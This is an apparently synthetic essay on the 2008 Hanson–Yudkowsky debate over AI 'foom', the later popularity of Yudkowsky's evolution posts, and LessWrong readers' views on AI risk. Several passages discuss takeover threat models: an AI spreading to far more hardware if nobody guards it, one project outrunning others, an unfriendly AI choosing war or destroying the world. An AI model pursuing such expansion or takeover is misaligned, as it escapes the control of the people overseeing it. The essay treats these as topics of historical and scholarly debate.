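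On 1 December, Yudkowsky used interest on a bond to explain the effect of self-improvement. A $100 bond that pays 10 per cent a year brings in $300 over 30 years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests the interest at the same rate, the $100 grows to about $1,745. People already reinvest knowledge by using discoveries to make more discoveries, but an AI could also use its discoveries to improve its own mind.

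Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement would always produce a takeoff. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, an AI program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared an improving AI with a pile of uranium, in which each split atom may cause others to split. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more, and *k* is below 1, one improvement eventually leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), counting the first, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* is above 1, improvements multiply until something else limits them. Adding uranium can push a pile past this threshold without changing how atoms split, and extra computing power might do the same for an AI.

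Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve explosively. He thought progress would be gradual only if returns diminished at a very particular rate. One reader found this intuition convincing only if nothing slowed the process down, and asked to see equations with specific numbers.

A simple equation shows why the reader was right to ask. Let *I* be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate

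d*I*/d*t* = *I*<sup>*a*</sup>

If *a* is 1, ability grows exponentially, like the reinvested bond. If *a* is 1.5, ability becomes infinite after two units of time, which in practice means it grows until it reaches some physical limit. If *a* is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. The first takes 0.83 units of time and the second takes 1.17. Doublings slow down in this way for any value of *a* between 0 and 1, so progress can be gradual without a precise coincidence, as long as returns diminish fast enough.

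Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against diminishing returns. If better brains had become steadily harder to find, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, not a hundred times. Natural selection produced these improvements without any understanding of brains, and he saw no reason why understanding should make the search harder.

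He assumed that selection pressure stayed roughly constant, but allowed that selection on our ancestors' brains may have grown stronger. Stronger selection could have masked diminishing returns. Conditions may also have favoured intelligence only for a while, and only a species for which everything went well would be there to study the record. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2004 about evolution's past success. Fossils also can't show what happens above the human level. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky returned to what the evolution of brains implies about AI, and called the economics of an intelligence explosion an open problem.

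Yudkowsky's comparison of speeds is better supported. In "Hard Takeoff", from 2 December, he noted that our ancestors' brains had grown about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 performed two billion steps a second. But an AI can use more hardware only if someone supplies it or fails to guard it, and some problems don't get much easier with more computing. He suggested that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI only ten times faster at improving designs.

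### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson estimated total world output since two million BC. For most of that time people lived near subsistence, so output roughly followed population. He found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fitted the 54 data points well. He tried two models, one that added the modes together and another, which he preferred, that allowed some transitions between modes to be more gradual than others.

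| Growth mode | Doubling time when modes are added | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The figures for industry differ because, in the preferred model, the change from farming to industry is unfinished. The economy as a whole was doubling about every 15 years, but its fastest-growing part was doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson added a growth mode before foraging, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry.

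In "Outside View of the Singularity", published three days before Yudkowsky's June post, Hanson used these modes to forecast another. He thought the next change was perhaps already due and would be well overdue in a century. The change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to a month. In the preferred model, each mode grew about 150 to 240 times faster than the one before it. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by a similar factor gives a new doubling time of about one to two weeks.

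This precision depends heavily on the choice of model. When Hanson simply added the modes, the same reasoning gave a next doubling time of between about two and a half weeks and four years. The two models fitted the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent. The data from before 10,000 BC also consisted of only two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million some 1.25 million years later. Hanson told Yudkowsky he saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

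Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's forecast was the same whatever the next big invention turned out to be. He could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but not that these drugs and a self-improving AI would both shorten it to a month. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possibilities together, and that he was unsure which inventions would bring which growth rates.

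### Who gains from a new mode

A faster mode can begin in one place, so Hanson also asked how far its first users get ahead of everyone else. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to information leaks, since people could watch their neighbours farm, copy a machine or hire someone who understood it. Shared standards made copying easier. He thought the trend toward smaller gaps was a good sign for the future.

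The gains from farming and industry were unequal, though more widely shared than those from the origin of life. Farmers displaced foragers from most good land, as Hanson acknowledged, and the countries that industrialised early came to rule much of the world. Three or four cases are also little evidence for a trend.

Hanson's modern example was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of hypertext. This was self-improvement of a kind, and the team understood its importance years before almost anyone else. But the team did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky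 was astonished to see a mouse compared with a self-improving AI, since Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged.

In "Evolved Desires", from December 2008, Hanson considered what creatures would want if no single power came to control the future. Creatures that made the best choices for perpetuating themselves would gradually make up most of the population, so a forecaster could predict their desires from what competition rewards. Competition would favour creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants, or the resources to support them, far into the future.

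Selection also affects how such creatures treat risk. Suppose one lineage grows 1.9-fold every generation, while another triples in good times and stays the same size in bad times, with good and bad times equally likely. If all members of the second lineage have good or bad times together, it typically grows by √(3 × 1), or about 1.73-fold, per generation and falls behind. If each member's luck is independent, the lineage grows by the average of 3 and 1, or twofold, and pulls ahead. Competition therefore favours caution about disasters that strike everyone at once, but much less caution about individual bad luck.

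This kind of selection requires competitors that differ and pass on their differences. Yudkowsky had argued in 2007 that companies do this poorly. AIs could do it much better, because software can copy itself exactly. But whoever builds AIs can also choose their aims directly, and selection would matter less if builders kept doing so. Bostrom had feared that a similar competition among uploads would remove everything that makes life worth living.

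### Whether one project could pull ahead

In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, a reader, probably Hanson, applied Hanson's 2006 argument about sharing to chimpanzees, saying they were left behind because useful genes can hardly ever cross between species. He again asked what would stop an AI's innovations from reaching other AIs, and also asked why even an unfriendly AI would go to war when it could trade.

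Yudkowsky answered that a takeoff would consist mostly of improvements to the AI's own thinking, and a person can't install a better way of thinking in his own brain. Even if many AIs traded improvements, humans would be left out, as chimpanzees were. He also doubted that AIs would trade much. Programmers in 2008 could not buy knowledge and add it to their own systems, because each system represented knowledge in its own way.

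He also rejected the idea that specialised AIs would match the full range of human abilities only as a group. Human abilities draw on many parts of the brain working together. He thought a machine that did biological research as well as people could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can probably make light bulbs.

The argument from chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky's view that humans could not keep up with AI, but it is much weaker evidence on whether one AI could outrun all the others. People can learn from each other partly because their brains share a design, as he had argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. AIs with very different designs would lack this advantage. But AIs of the same design could exchange skills more easily than people can, since one could copy what another had learned without studying it. Rivals might also steal a program or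 hire its programmers, and none of these ways of catching up has a close parallel in biology.

### Whether to trust an untested theory

Yudkowsky called Hanson's method a "surface" extrapolation, meaning that Hanson extended a trend without asking whether its causes would continue. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over their work, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up, even though the law had held for decades. He admitted that this reasoning might show only that progress should speed up, not by how much.

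Hanson answered in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" (19 November) that every comparison ignores some details, and that the useful details depend on the question. For example, a hammer's length and head weight are needed to work out how hard it can hit, but its colour and texture are more useful for deciding whether it would look good on a wall. Economists had spent decades testing which features of a growing economy matter, whereas hardly anyone except Yudkowsky had used his ideas about optimisation. In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson advised testing a new theory on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones. His account of near and far thinking implied that mistakes are hard to notice in remote cases.

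Hanson had already tried such a test in June. He reasoned that if changes to the optimisation process matter most, history should speed up most when they occur. He listed five major events in the fossil record: the first cells, threadlike bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and animals. Perhaps two of these were the kind of change Yudkowsky had emphasised. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as such changes in human history. Hanson replied that few early farmers could write, and that writing had not helped farming much. He added that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

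Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed things up if past ones had not. In November, Yudkowsky wrote that it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions, and that population is a poor measure of how good a design is. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better, it can replace the old kind while the number of wolves falls, because the supply of rabbits is limited. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

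The wolf example shows that Hanson's test could miss real improvements. But Yudkowsky did not run a better test, so his theory remained mostly an explanation of events he already knew about. He asked Hanson which theories could have been tested before human intelligence existed and would have predicted its effects. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. His rule protects people from bad theories, but those who follow it will sometimes fail to foresee an event with no close precedent.

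### What the rise of humans is a case of

Hanson saw the rise of humans as one of several jumps in the growth rate, broadly similar to those brought by farming and industry, whereas Yudkowsky saw it as a change in what does the designing, with the first replicator as its only real predecessor. Farming had not occurred to Yudkowsky when he listed major innovations. He thought it mattered mainly because it fed more people, some of whom could then specialise.

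Hanson's figures give limited support for putting humans and farming in the same series. He measures growth before foraging by the size of animal brains, which he acknowledged in 1998 doesn't translate directly into economic output, so the apparent speed-up when humans arrived compares two different things. Farming and industry are more comparable with each other, but the same species did the inventing in both, so neither shows what happens when a new kind of mind takes over the work. The rise of humans does, and it supports Yudkowsky's view that such a change can be enormous. It is weaker evidence for his view that the change would be sudden, because people spent most of their history as foragers whose numbers doubled about every 250,000 years.

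Measurements from 2025 looked more like Hanson's gradual, shared progress than a foom. In March the research organisation METR reported that the length of software tasks AIs could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Leads between developers were also short. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a freely downloadable model that roughly matched one OpenAI had introduced only months earlier. AI had begun to speed up its own development, but the measured effect could be small. In May Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Yudkowsky had said in December 2008 that it would count against him to some degree if researchers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability.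 The 2025 results could not test his further prediction that an AI could not keep improving smoothly well past the ablest humans without an explosion. Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on what kind of AI would come first, since general-purpose language models arrived before any emulation of a human brain. Hanson's economy that doubles within weeks had not appeared either, though he had allowed a century for it.

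## Why the evolution posts became standard reading

At the start of November 2007, Yudkowsky planned to publish a single post, *Fake Utility Functions*, arguing that no simple goal would make a powerful AI safe. He wrote 34 other posts first, and explained why in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* on 6 December. He wanted an example of intelligent people misjudging what a simple criterion leads to, and the best one he knew was the biologists who had expected predators to limit their own breeding.

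Yudkowsky first thought he could mention the biologists in passing. The story got too long for that, so he started a separate post about them. A few hours later, he noticed that he had explained a lot of basic evolutionary theory and hadn't yet reached the biologists. He moved the theory into a new document and called it *An Alien God*. That post also grew too long, so he split off two more.

The same thing kept happening for five weeks. The table gives the posts in order of publication, with the purpose each group served.

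| Dates in 2007 | Posts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 November | *An Alien God*, "The Wonder of Evolution", *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* | To introduce natural selection |
| 7 November | *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* | To show experts misjudging a simple criterion |
| 8–10 November | "Fake Selfishness", "Fake Morality", *Fake Optimization Criteria* | To show people crediting one principle with choices they make for other reasons |
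| 11–15 November | *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, "Evolutionary Psychology", *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, *Thou Art Godshatter*, "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values" | To explain why people have many separate desires |
| 16–19 November | *Evolving to Extinction*, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, "Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You" | To rule out genetic fitness as a goal, and to show how badly evolution works as a servant |
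| 20–26 November | "Artificial Addition", "Truly Part Of You", "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)", "Leaky Generalizations", *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, "Lost Purposes", "Purpose and Pragmatism" | To show how much of what people want is missing from an instruction, or from the goal of happiness |
| 27 November – 4 December | Nine posts, from "The Affect Heuristic" to "Uncritical Supercriticality" | To explain why people who find one good idea credit it with everything good |

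Yudkowsky's account covers 31 of the 34 posts. The other three appear in a list by Zahra (2009), a reader who numbered Yudkowsky's posts to summarise each in a sentence. They are the failed calculation of a speed limit for evolution, the attack on Stephen Jay Gould, and "The Simple Math of Everything", which recommends learning the basic mathematics of many fields. None was necessary for the argument about AI. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had been planning to say a few words about evolution anyway, so the argument was not his only reason for writing about it.

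He also said he covered the biology because readers who understood evolution would find it easier to drop their human assumptions when they tried to picture other nonhuman processes. His reasons for writing the posts don't explain why people were still reading them years later.

### Five explanations

The posts may have lasted for several reasons, and each reason predicts something different:

- They were premises of the argument about AI. If so, later posts about AI should keep linking to them, and the ones that the argument didn't need should have faded.
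- They gave a cause for the biases that the blog catalogued. Readers who came to learn about bias should then have welcomed them, and posts that trace a bias to evolution should be especially popular.
- They suited people who already enjoyed popular books about Darwinism. In that case almost any post on evolution should have done well, whether or not it had anything to do with AI.
- Yudkowsky wrote them well and linked them together. Posts on the same subject should then differ greatly in popularity, and the ones with the most links should do best.
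- Later editors kept them in view. Posts that the editors left out should then have sunk, even if they were as good as the others.

More than one of these can be true, and some of the evidence fits several of them.

### What readers remembered

The first comments on *Fake Fake Utility Functions* were mostly positive. One reader called it an annotated bibliography and wanted one every month. Another had realised he should be reading the posts in order, but couldn't find a way to do so without opening dozens of browser tabs. Only one reader complained about the subject, saying he had enjoyed the blog more when it was just about bias and suggesting that Yudkowsky start his own blog.

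A better test came on 27 February 2009, when Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Most Important Thing You Learned*, asked readers which one thing from his Overcoming Bias posts stood out as most important. He was deciding what to put in a book. Of about fifty answers, some of which arrived years later, only four clearly name the evolution posts:

- One reader had learned to stop thinking of the mind as a blank slate, and ranked "study evolutionary psychology" second.
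- Another chose *Thou Art Godshatter*, which had cured a habit of inventing simple utility functions to explain human behaviour.
- A third put the idea of adaptation-executers third, after a post about rote learning in schools and the series on quantum physics.
- The fourth mentioned "the Evolution sequence" as one of several useful things before choosing something else.

Most of the others named posts about evidence, probability, belief or quantum physics. Three chose Yudkowsky's account of intelligence as a process that steers the future, and one of the three compared it with evolution. Another was struck by a line in *Surprised by Brains*. So the evolutionary reasoning reached a few more people than the four answers suggest, but most of them clearly valued other things more.

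This counts somewhat against the idea that the blog's audience came to read about evolution. It also gives little support to the explanation based on bias, since none of the four said that evolution had helped them understand a particular error. The thread is less informative about whether the posts mattered as premises, because people asked for the most important thing they have learned will usually name a conclusion or a rule they can use, and may forget the background that made it convincing. The reader who chose *Thou Art Godshatter* is an exception, having learned from it almost exactly what Yudkowsky wrote it to teach.

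### Scores

LessWrong shows a score for each post, roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. *Thou Art Godshatter* has about 250 points and *An Alien God* about 245. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* has about 130, the attack on Gould 60 and the speed-limit post 12.

Readers cast all of these votes after LessWrong opened in late February 2009 and Yudkowsky's old posts moved there from Overcoming Bias. Some voters had probably read the posts when they first appeared, but the votes don't measure how popular each post was in 2007. The scores also favour well-known posts, because more people see them and can vote. In recent years, votes from established users have counted for more than votes from newcomers.

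With those cautions, the scores can still be compared. The 33 posts that Yudkowsky published in October 2007, just before he turned to evolution, have a median score of 115, even counting meet-up notices. The six posts on evolution from the first week of November have a median of about 117. The subject of evolution therefore made little difference to the scores, which again counts against readers' taste for Darwinism as the explanation.

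The differences between the evolution posts are much larger. *An Alien God* has about twenty times the score of the speed-limit post, though Yudkowsky published them two days apart. Readers did discuss the speed-limit post, which has 105 comments, compared with 89 for *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. But its calculation was wrong, so there was little reason to recommend it. *An Alien God* has no equations, and its picture of evolution as a blind and mindless god is easy to remember. The difference in scores would make sense if the quality of the writing mattered, although a post can also be popular because it is right.

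*Fake Utility Functions*, which the evolution posts were meant to prepare readers for, has only 74 points, less than a third as many as two of those posts. This suggests that people didn't value the evolution posts purely as steps towards its conclusion. One possible reason for its lower score is that Yudkowsky made the same case again in *Value is Fragile*, which has 177 points, and readers may have preferred the later version.

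The post scores support the explanation based on bias better than the readers' answers do. "Expecting Short Inferential Distances" has 428 points, by far the most of any post from October 2007. It gives an evolutionary explanation of a bias, arguing that people expect to be understood too quickly because our ancestors lived in small groups where everyone knew much the same things. Yudkowsky joked that his month-long detour demonstrated the problem well. But the post also gives practical advice about explaining things, and many readers may like it for that alone.

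### Links

The posts depend on one another so heavily that a reader who starts with one soon finds the rest. Yudkowsky wrote 14 of the 20 highest-scoring posts that link to *An Alien God*. A newcomer who opened his posts on morality, consciousness or AI would find a link back to the evolution posts in each.

MIRI counted some of these links in 2013, while planning an electronic book of the Sequences. In "Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook", it listed posts that were not yet in the plan but that planned posts often linked to. "Thou Art Godshatter" had 14 links from planned posts, fewer than only two others: a post connecting thermodynamics with knowledge, with 22, and one on why detailed predictions are less likely to come true, with 16. "Lost Purposes" had nine and "Fake Morality" had three.

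Other writers have also kept linking to *An Alien God*. Scott Alexander linked to it in "Meditations on Moloch", his July 2014 essay about how competition can destroy what the competitors value. The list of better-scoring links includes 16 posts from 2020 or later. Their most common subject is AI, with at least six posts, including one from October 2025 about what a gradual takeoff would do to humanity. This is what one would expect if *An Alien God* still served as a premise, but people also use it for other purposes, as several of the other posts are about philosophy or evolution itself.

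### Reruns, the book and reading groups

In 2011, volunteers on LessWrong began reposting Yudkowsky's old posts in their original order so people could discuss them again. They reached *An Alien God* on 14 October. The rerun got only ten points, and it isn't evidence of special interest in evolution, because the volunteers were reposting everything.

MIRI's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) is a selection of around 340 pieces by Yudkowsky, arranged as six books in one volume. In *Announcement*, a post from the same month as the book, MIRI explained that it chose the title to warn off people who expected a self-help book or an academic text. It wanted readers who liked, or could at least tolerate, strange intellectual topics.

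Twelve evolution posts form a section called "The Simple Math of Evolution", which opens the third of the six books. The section runs from *An Alien God* to *Thou Art Godshatter*. It is one of 26, so evolution takes up only about 4 per cent of the essays. The section was already in the 2013 plan, when MIRI added "Evolutionary Psychology" because so many other posts referred to it. The speed-limit post and the attack on Gould are not in the book.

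Both omitted posts have low scores, as the explanation based on editors predicts. But the editors presumably left out the speed-limit post because it was wrong and added "Evolutionary Psychology" because it was already important to other posts. Editing probably strengthened preferences that already existed. MIRI also asked readers what to include, and they disagreed. One listed *Fake Fake Utility Functions* among the posts to leave out, while another thought it and the posts it describes were important. A third wanted *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* included because it had made clear to him that an AI could destroy the world without hating anyone.

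The book is so long that people have written substitutes for it. Quaerendo's *Rationality: Abridged* (2018) gives the book's length as 1,750 pages and summarises each of the 26 sections in two or three pages. Zahra began a similar project in 2009 but summarised only the first 27 posts, stopping more than 120 posts before *An Alien God*. Three of his summaries already mention evolution, including one on why people find it hard to think clearly about politics.

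According to Quaerendo, Yudkowsky says in the book's preface that he wishes he had put practising the skills before learning the theory, and had written more about everyday life and about action rather than belief. He also wishes he had organised the material better and been more courteous. If he had written the book that way, the evolution posts might have had a smaller place, since they are nearly all theory.

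Reading groups have followed the order of the book. One on LessWrong reached "The Simple Math of Evolution" in October 2015. Another meets at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference centre whose owners also run LessWrong. *An Alien God* was on the programme for its 44th meeting in July 2025, nearly 18 years after Yudkowsky wrote the post. As with the reruns, the groups read the evolution posts mainly because they were reading the whole collection.

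The evolution posts seem to have become standard reading mostly because the Sequences as a whole did, and because so many of the other posts referred readers to them. The exceptions are *An Alien God* and *Thou Art Godshatter*, which are much more popular than most of the collection. Both are vividly written and useful in arguments about AI. It's unclear from the record which of these advantages mattered more, because the most technical evolution post was also mistaken and the least necessary to the argument about AI.

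### The argument about originality

If the posts had only repeated biology textbooks, people could have read a textbook instead. In *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, Muehlhauser (2012) asked how much of the Sequences was new. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, wrote that the posts on evolution "mostly cover material you can find in any good evolutionary biology textbook". He added that neuroscientists and economists had studied the complexity of human values in more detail, and that earlier writers had made many of Yudkowsky's points about AI.

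Muehlhauser said in the comments that if he could save only one book from destruction, he would choose the Sequences. He was not trying to discredit them, but he worried that readers who saw few citations would think the ideas were more eccentric or more original than they were, and would struggle to find the academic work.

Yudkowsky objected strongly. Someone had already announced on Twitter that the Sequences were mostly not original, and he thought any reader could have predicted this. But he agreed with Muehlhauser about evolution. He said his posts on standard science were not original and didn't pretend to be, since they named or quoted their sources. His complaint was about the philosophical parts. He argued that one can find a philosopher who reached almost any conclusion, but that the philosopher may not have reached it for the same reasons or used it in the same way.

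Yudkowsky added that he had never met anyone who thought the Sequences were more original than they are. Muehlhauser replied that he met such people all the time. One commenter in the discussion was an example, and supposed that "foom" and friendly AI were Yudkowsky's own ideas. Others traced foom to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and credited Nick Bostrom with friendly AI. Muehlhauser accepted part of Yudkowsky's complaint and added a note to his essay saying that most of the content of the Sequences was probably original.

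A doctor who had not read the Sequences wrote that the dispute had made him less likely to do so, and a little less likely to give money to the Institute. Another reader, who had degrees in philosophy and psychology, told him that the alternative was a few hundred difficult scholarly books he would never open. The doctor agreed to try some of the posts.

Other comments in *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia* suggest what readers got from material that was not new. One commenter found nearly all the ideas obvious, but valued the catchy phrases because they made the ideas easier to recall. Another compared Yudkowsky's philosophical views with a survey of professional philosophers, and could predict most of Yudkowsky's views by choosing the answer that best fitted the naturalism of Daniel Dennett, who is well known for his popular books about Darwin. This is the best evidence that the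 Sequences suited people who already liked such books, although it concerns Yudkowsky's beliefs rather than his readers.

Yudkowsky thought a list of references would send few people to the originals, because they would assume they had already read the contents on LessWrong. He preferred to tell them that other authors had written in the same spirit about different things. He recommended, among other works, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the chapter by Tooby and Cosmides that had given him the idea of adaptation-executers.

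## How the blog's readers came to the case for AI risk

Yudkowsky had spent years trying to interest people in AI before he wrote about bias. According to Timelines, the first email on SL4, his mailing list about superintelligent machines and other future technology, dates from February 2000. In *History of Less Wrong*, Deku-shrub writes that other members' reasoning often frustrated Yudkowsky. He tried to teach them Bayes's theorem, failed, and went largely quiet to work on AI safety directly. When he made less progress than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping to find and train more researchers.

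His own account is similar. In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", a March 2009 essay that MIRI reprinted in its 2015 book, he wrote that after years of getting bogged down he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he set out to produce the supporters he lacked. In 2011 he gave scope insensitivity as an example of what they needed to know about. This is the tendency to care about as much when thousands of lives are at stake as when millions are. He said that saving the world through AI research can't compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience has heard of such ideas.

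### A year of preparation

In December 2007 Yudkowsky added a note to *Fake Utility Functions* saying that "we're not yet ready to discuss Friendly AI, as such" and that doing so would take much more preparation. In the post he quoted the psychologist Norman Maier, who advised groups to discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone suggests a solution. Yudkowsky thought people proposed solutions to Friendly AI so quickly because they hadn't seen how hard the problem was. When a reader asked where the posts were heading, he answered that he didn't plan to surprise anyone with a grand conclusion. He wanted people to understand the question, which in his experience was the main difficulty.

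He was open about his interest in AI. The day before, in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, he had told readers to expect many more posts relevant to his AI work. A commenter on that post had just seen him on television talking about the singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people transform the world.

Teaching the premises first let readers judge a claim about foxes or ice cream before they knew what it would support. But someone who accepts premises one at a time over several months can easily overrate the argument built from them, a mistake Yudkowsky had described in his 2006 chapter on biases.

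During 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about AI more and more openly. In June he discussed the range of possible minds and argued that no moral argument would persuade all of them. Over the summer he wrote about morality, and in September he described how he had given up his early belief that any superintelligence would be good. His debate with Hanson followed in November.

On 11 December he published *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his conclusions about AI. He argued that programmers should not build an AI that values a collection of things they happen to approve of, such as socialism or making people happy. He added that several series of posts had been about this point, including the one that ended with *Fake Utility Functions*. He also wrote that a safe AI would need a guarantee that its goals would survive a billion rounds of changes to its own program.

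When a commenter complained that there had been no visible progress since 2004, someone replied in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why* that Overcoming Bias was getting over a quarter of a million page views a month. So at least one supporter counted the blog's readers as progress on AI.

Some of those readers had come for other reasons. One had suggested a year earlier that Yudkowsky start his own blog and leave Overcoming Bias to the subject of bias. The reader who recommended the archives to friends in October 2008 thought the posts were worthwhile even for people who found the ideas about AI silly. He wasn't sure whether he found them silly himself, since his feeling that they were far-fetched might be a bias. A friend had told him that he tended to latch on to very clever people and adopt their beliefs, so he thought he should be a little careful with Yudkowsky.

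### The ban on AI topics

Yudkowsky posted "The Thing That I Protect" on 7 February 2009. According to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), he was working for a future much better than the present, rather than for Friendly AI or even the preservation of human values in particular. Two days later he announced that he would stop writing about the singularity for two months, because too much of the blog had recently been about it and too little about rationality.

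By then Yudkowsky was preparing to leave Overcoming Bias. Someone had registered the address lesswrong.com on 10 December 2008, during the last weeks of his debate with Hanson. A test version of the site opened in late February, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. Its first material came from Yudkowsky's old posts, while Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The EA Forum quotes the new site's description of itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality".

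Until the end of April, LessWrong's first users were banned from discussing the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do). The site's introductory page explained that the ban was meant to stop the subject from drifting while the community was getting established. Users joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named", and the LessWrong wiki's *Topic That Must Not Be Named* records that the Singularity Institute became "The Institute that Must Not be Named". When one user stated a disagreement about AI, another thanked him and said the thread should go no further until May.

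In his March essay, Yudkowsky gave a broader reason for restraint. He argued that many causes, from atheism to marijuana legalisation, would gain if more people could face uncomfortable facts. Their supporters could share the work of teaching this, but only if each could "temporarily shut up about" their own cause. He expected many of the rationalists he created to take no interest in AI, and said this was fine. He also thought that telling people a project is the best thing they can do adds little to their motivation and invites them to compare it with every other good cause.

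The ban may have kept newcomers who would have left if they had met the AI argument first, and a suspicious reader could see that as its purpose. But Yudkowsky announced the ban publicly, let it expire after about nine weeks and called his institute's interest in spreading rationality a "not-so-hidden agenda", so it would have been a poor attempt at concealment. The connection with the institute also remained close. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2013) told readers that it maintained LessWrong and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content.

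### What readers said had changed their minds

On 25 February 2009, Yudkowsky posted *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, asking people what had first made them want to be rational. He had asked the same question at a recent Overcoming Bias meetup to break an awkward silence. He soon added that many of the replies mentioned finding Overcoming Bias, and asked people to name the particular post if they could remember it.

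Many of the stories are about religion, and several begin in childhood. One commenter's grandfather gave him a thin book that claimed to prove the Bible scientifically. The commenter stared at it for what felt like hours, decided that he wanted the truth whatever the consequences, and laughed with relief when he found the book had no good arguments. Another had stopped believing in Santa Claus and Jesus in about five minutes. A later commenter said he had been a "proto-rationalist" for as long as he could remember and had felt entirely alone until he found LessWrong.

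An economics student at George Mason University gave the clearest example of posts changing someone's mind. He had been a committed Christian, and he named the posts that helped him stop believing. They were about evidence, Occam's razor and the mistake of choosing a conclusion before looking for arguments, and none was about evolution or AI. He also credited his training in statistics and his discomfort with what he thought he had to believe about his gay friends, and wrote that such changes never have one true cause.

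Another commenter told a story about hatching chicks but warned that people are very bad at working out what influenced them. The warning applies to everyone in the thread. People who enjoyed the blog might also have remembered their childhoods as more rational than they were.

In December 2009 Anna Salamon, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the fear of heights and now worked for the institute, advertised on LessWrong for visiting fellows. She wrote that 15 of the site's readers had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects to reduce the risk of human extinction. Applicants presumably cared about such risks already, so the visits are better evidence of how readers came to work with the institute than of how they first became concerned.

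### What the surveys found

LessWrong surveyed its readers in 2009, receiving fewer than 200 responses, and again in 2011. *2011 Survey Results* reports 1,090 responses, 89 per cent of them from men. At least 519 respondents posted on the site, and many of the rest probably only read it. The median guess for the date of a singularity was 2067 in the first survey and 2080 in the second, so the typical respondent expected superintelligent machines to be decades away.

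In 2011 only 16.5 per cent chose unfriendly AI as the catastrophe that worried them most, although 38.5 per cent said they had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. Even if everyone who chose AI had read that much, about 57 per cent of these heavy readers must have chosen something else. One reader suggested the Singularity Institute had explained the issue badly. Another replied that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, people would have taken it as proof of groupthink.

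The next survey, in 2012, included a question about which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23 per cent, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5 per cent and AI with 13.5 per cent. In one of the surveys from these years, people who worked with computers gave similar answers, with 14.4 per cent choosing AI and 23.7 per cent an engineered pandemic.

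The wording matters because a plague that killed 95 per cent of people could leave enough survivors to rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference separately about disasters of different sizes before 2100. The table compares the participants' median estimates with the choices of LessWrong readers.

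| Catastrophe | LessWrong readers choosing it as most likely to kill over 90% of people (2012) | Oxford estimate: at least a billion deaths (2008) | Oxford estimate: extinction (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 23% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.1% | 10% | 5% |

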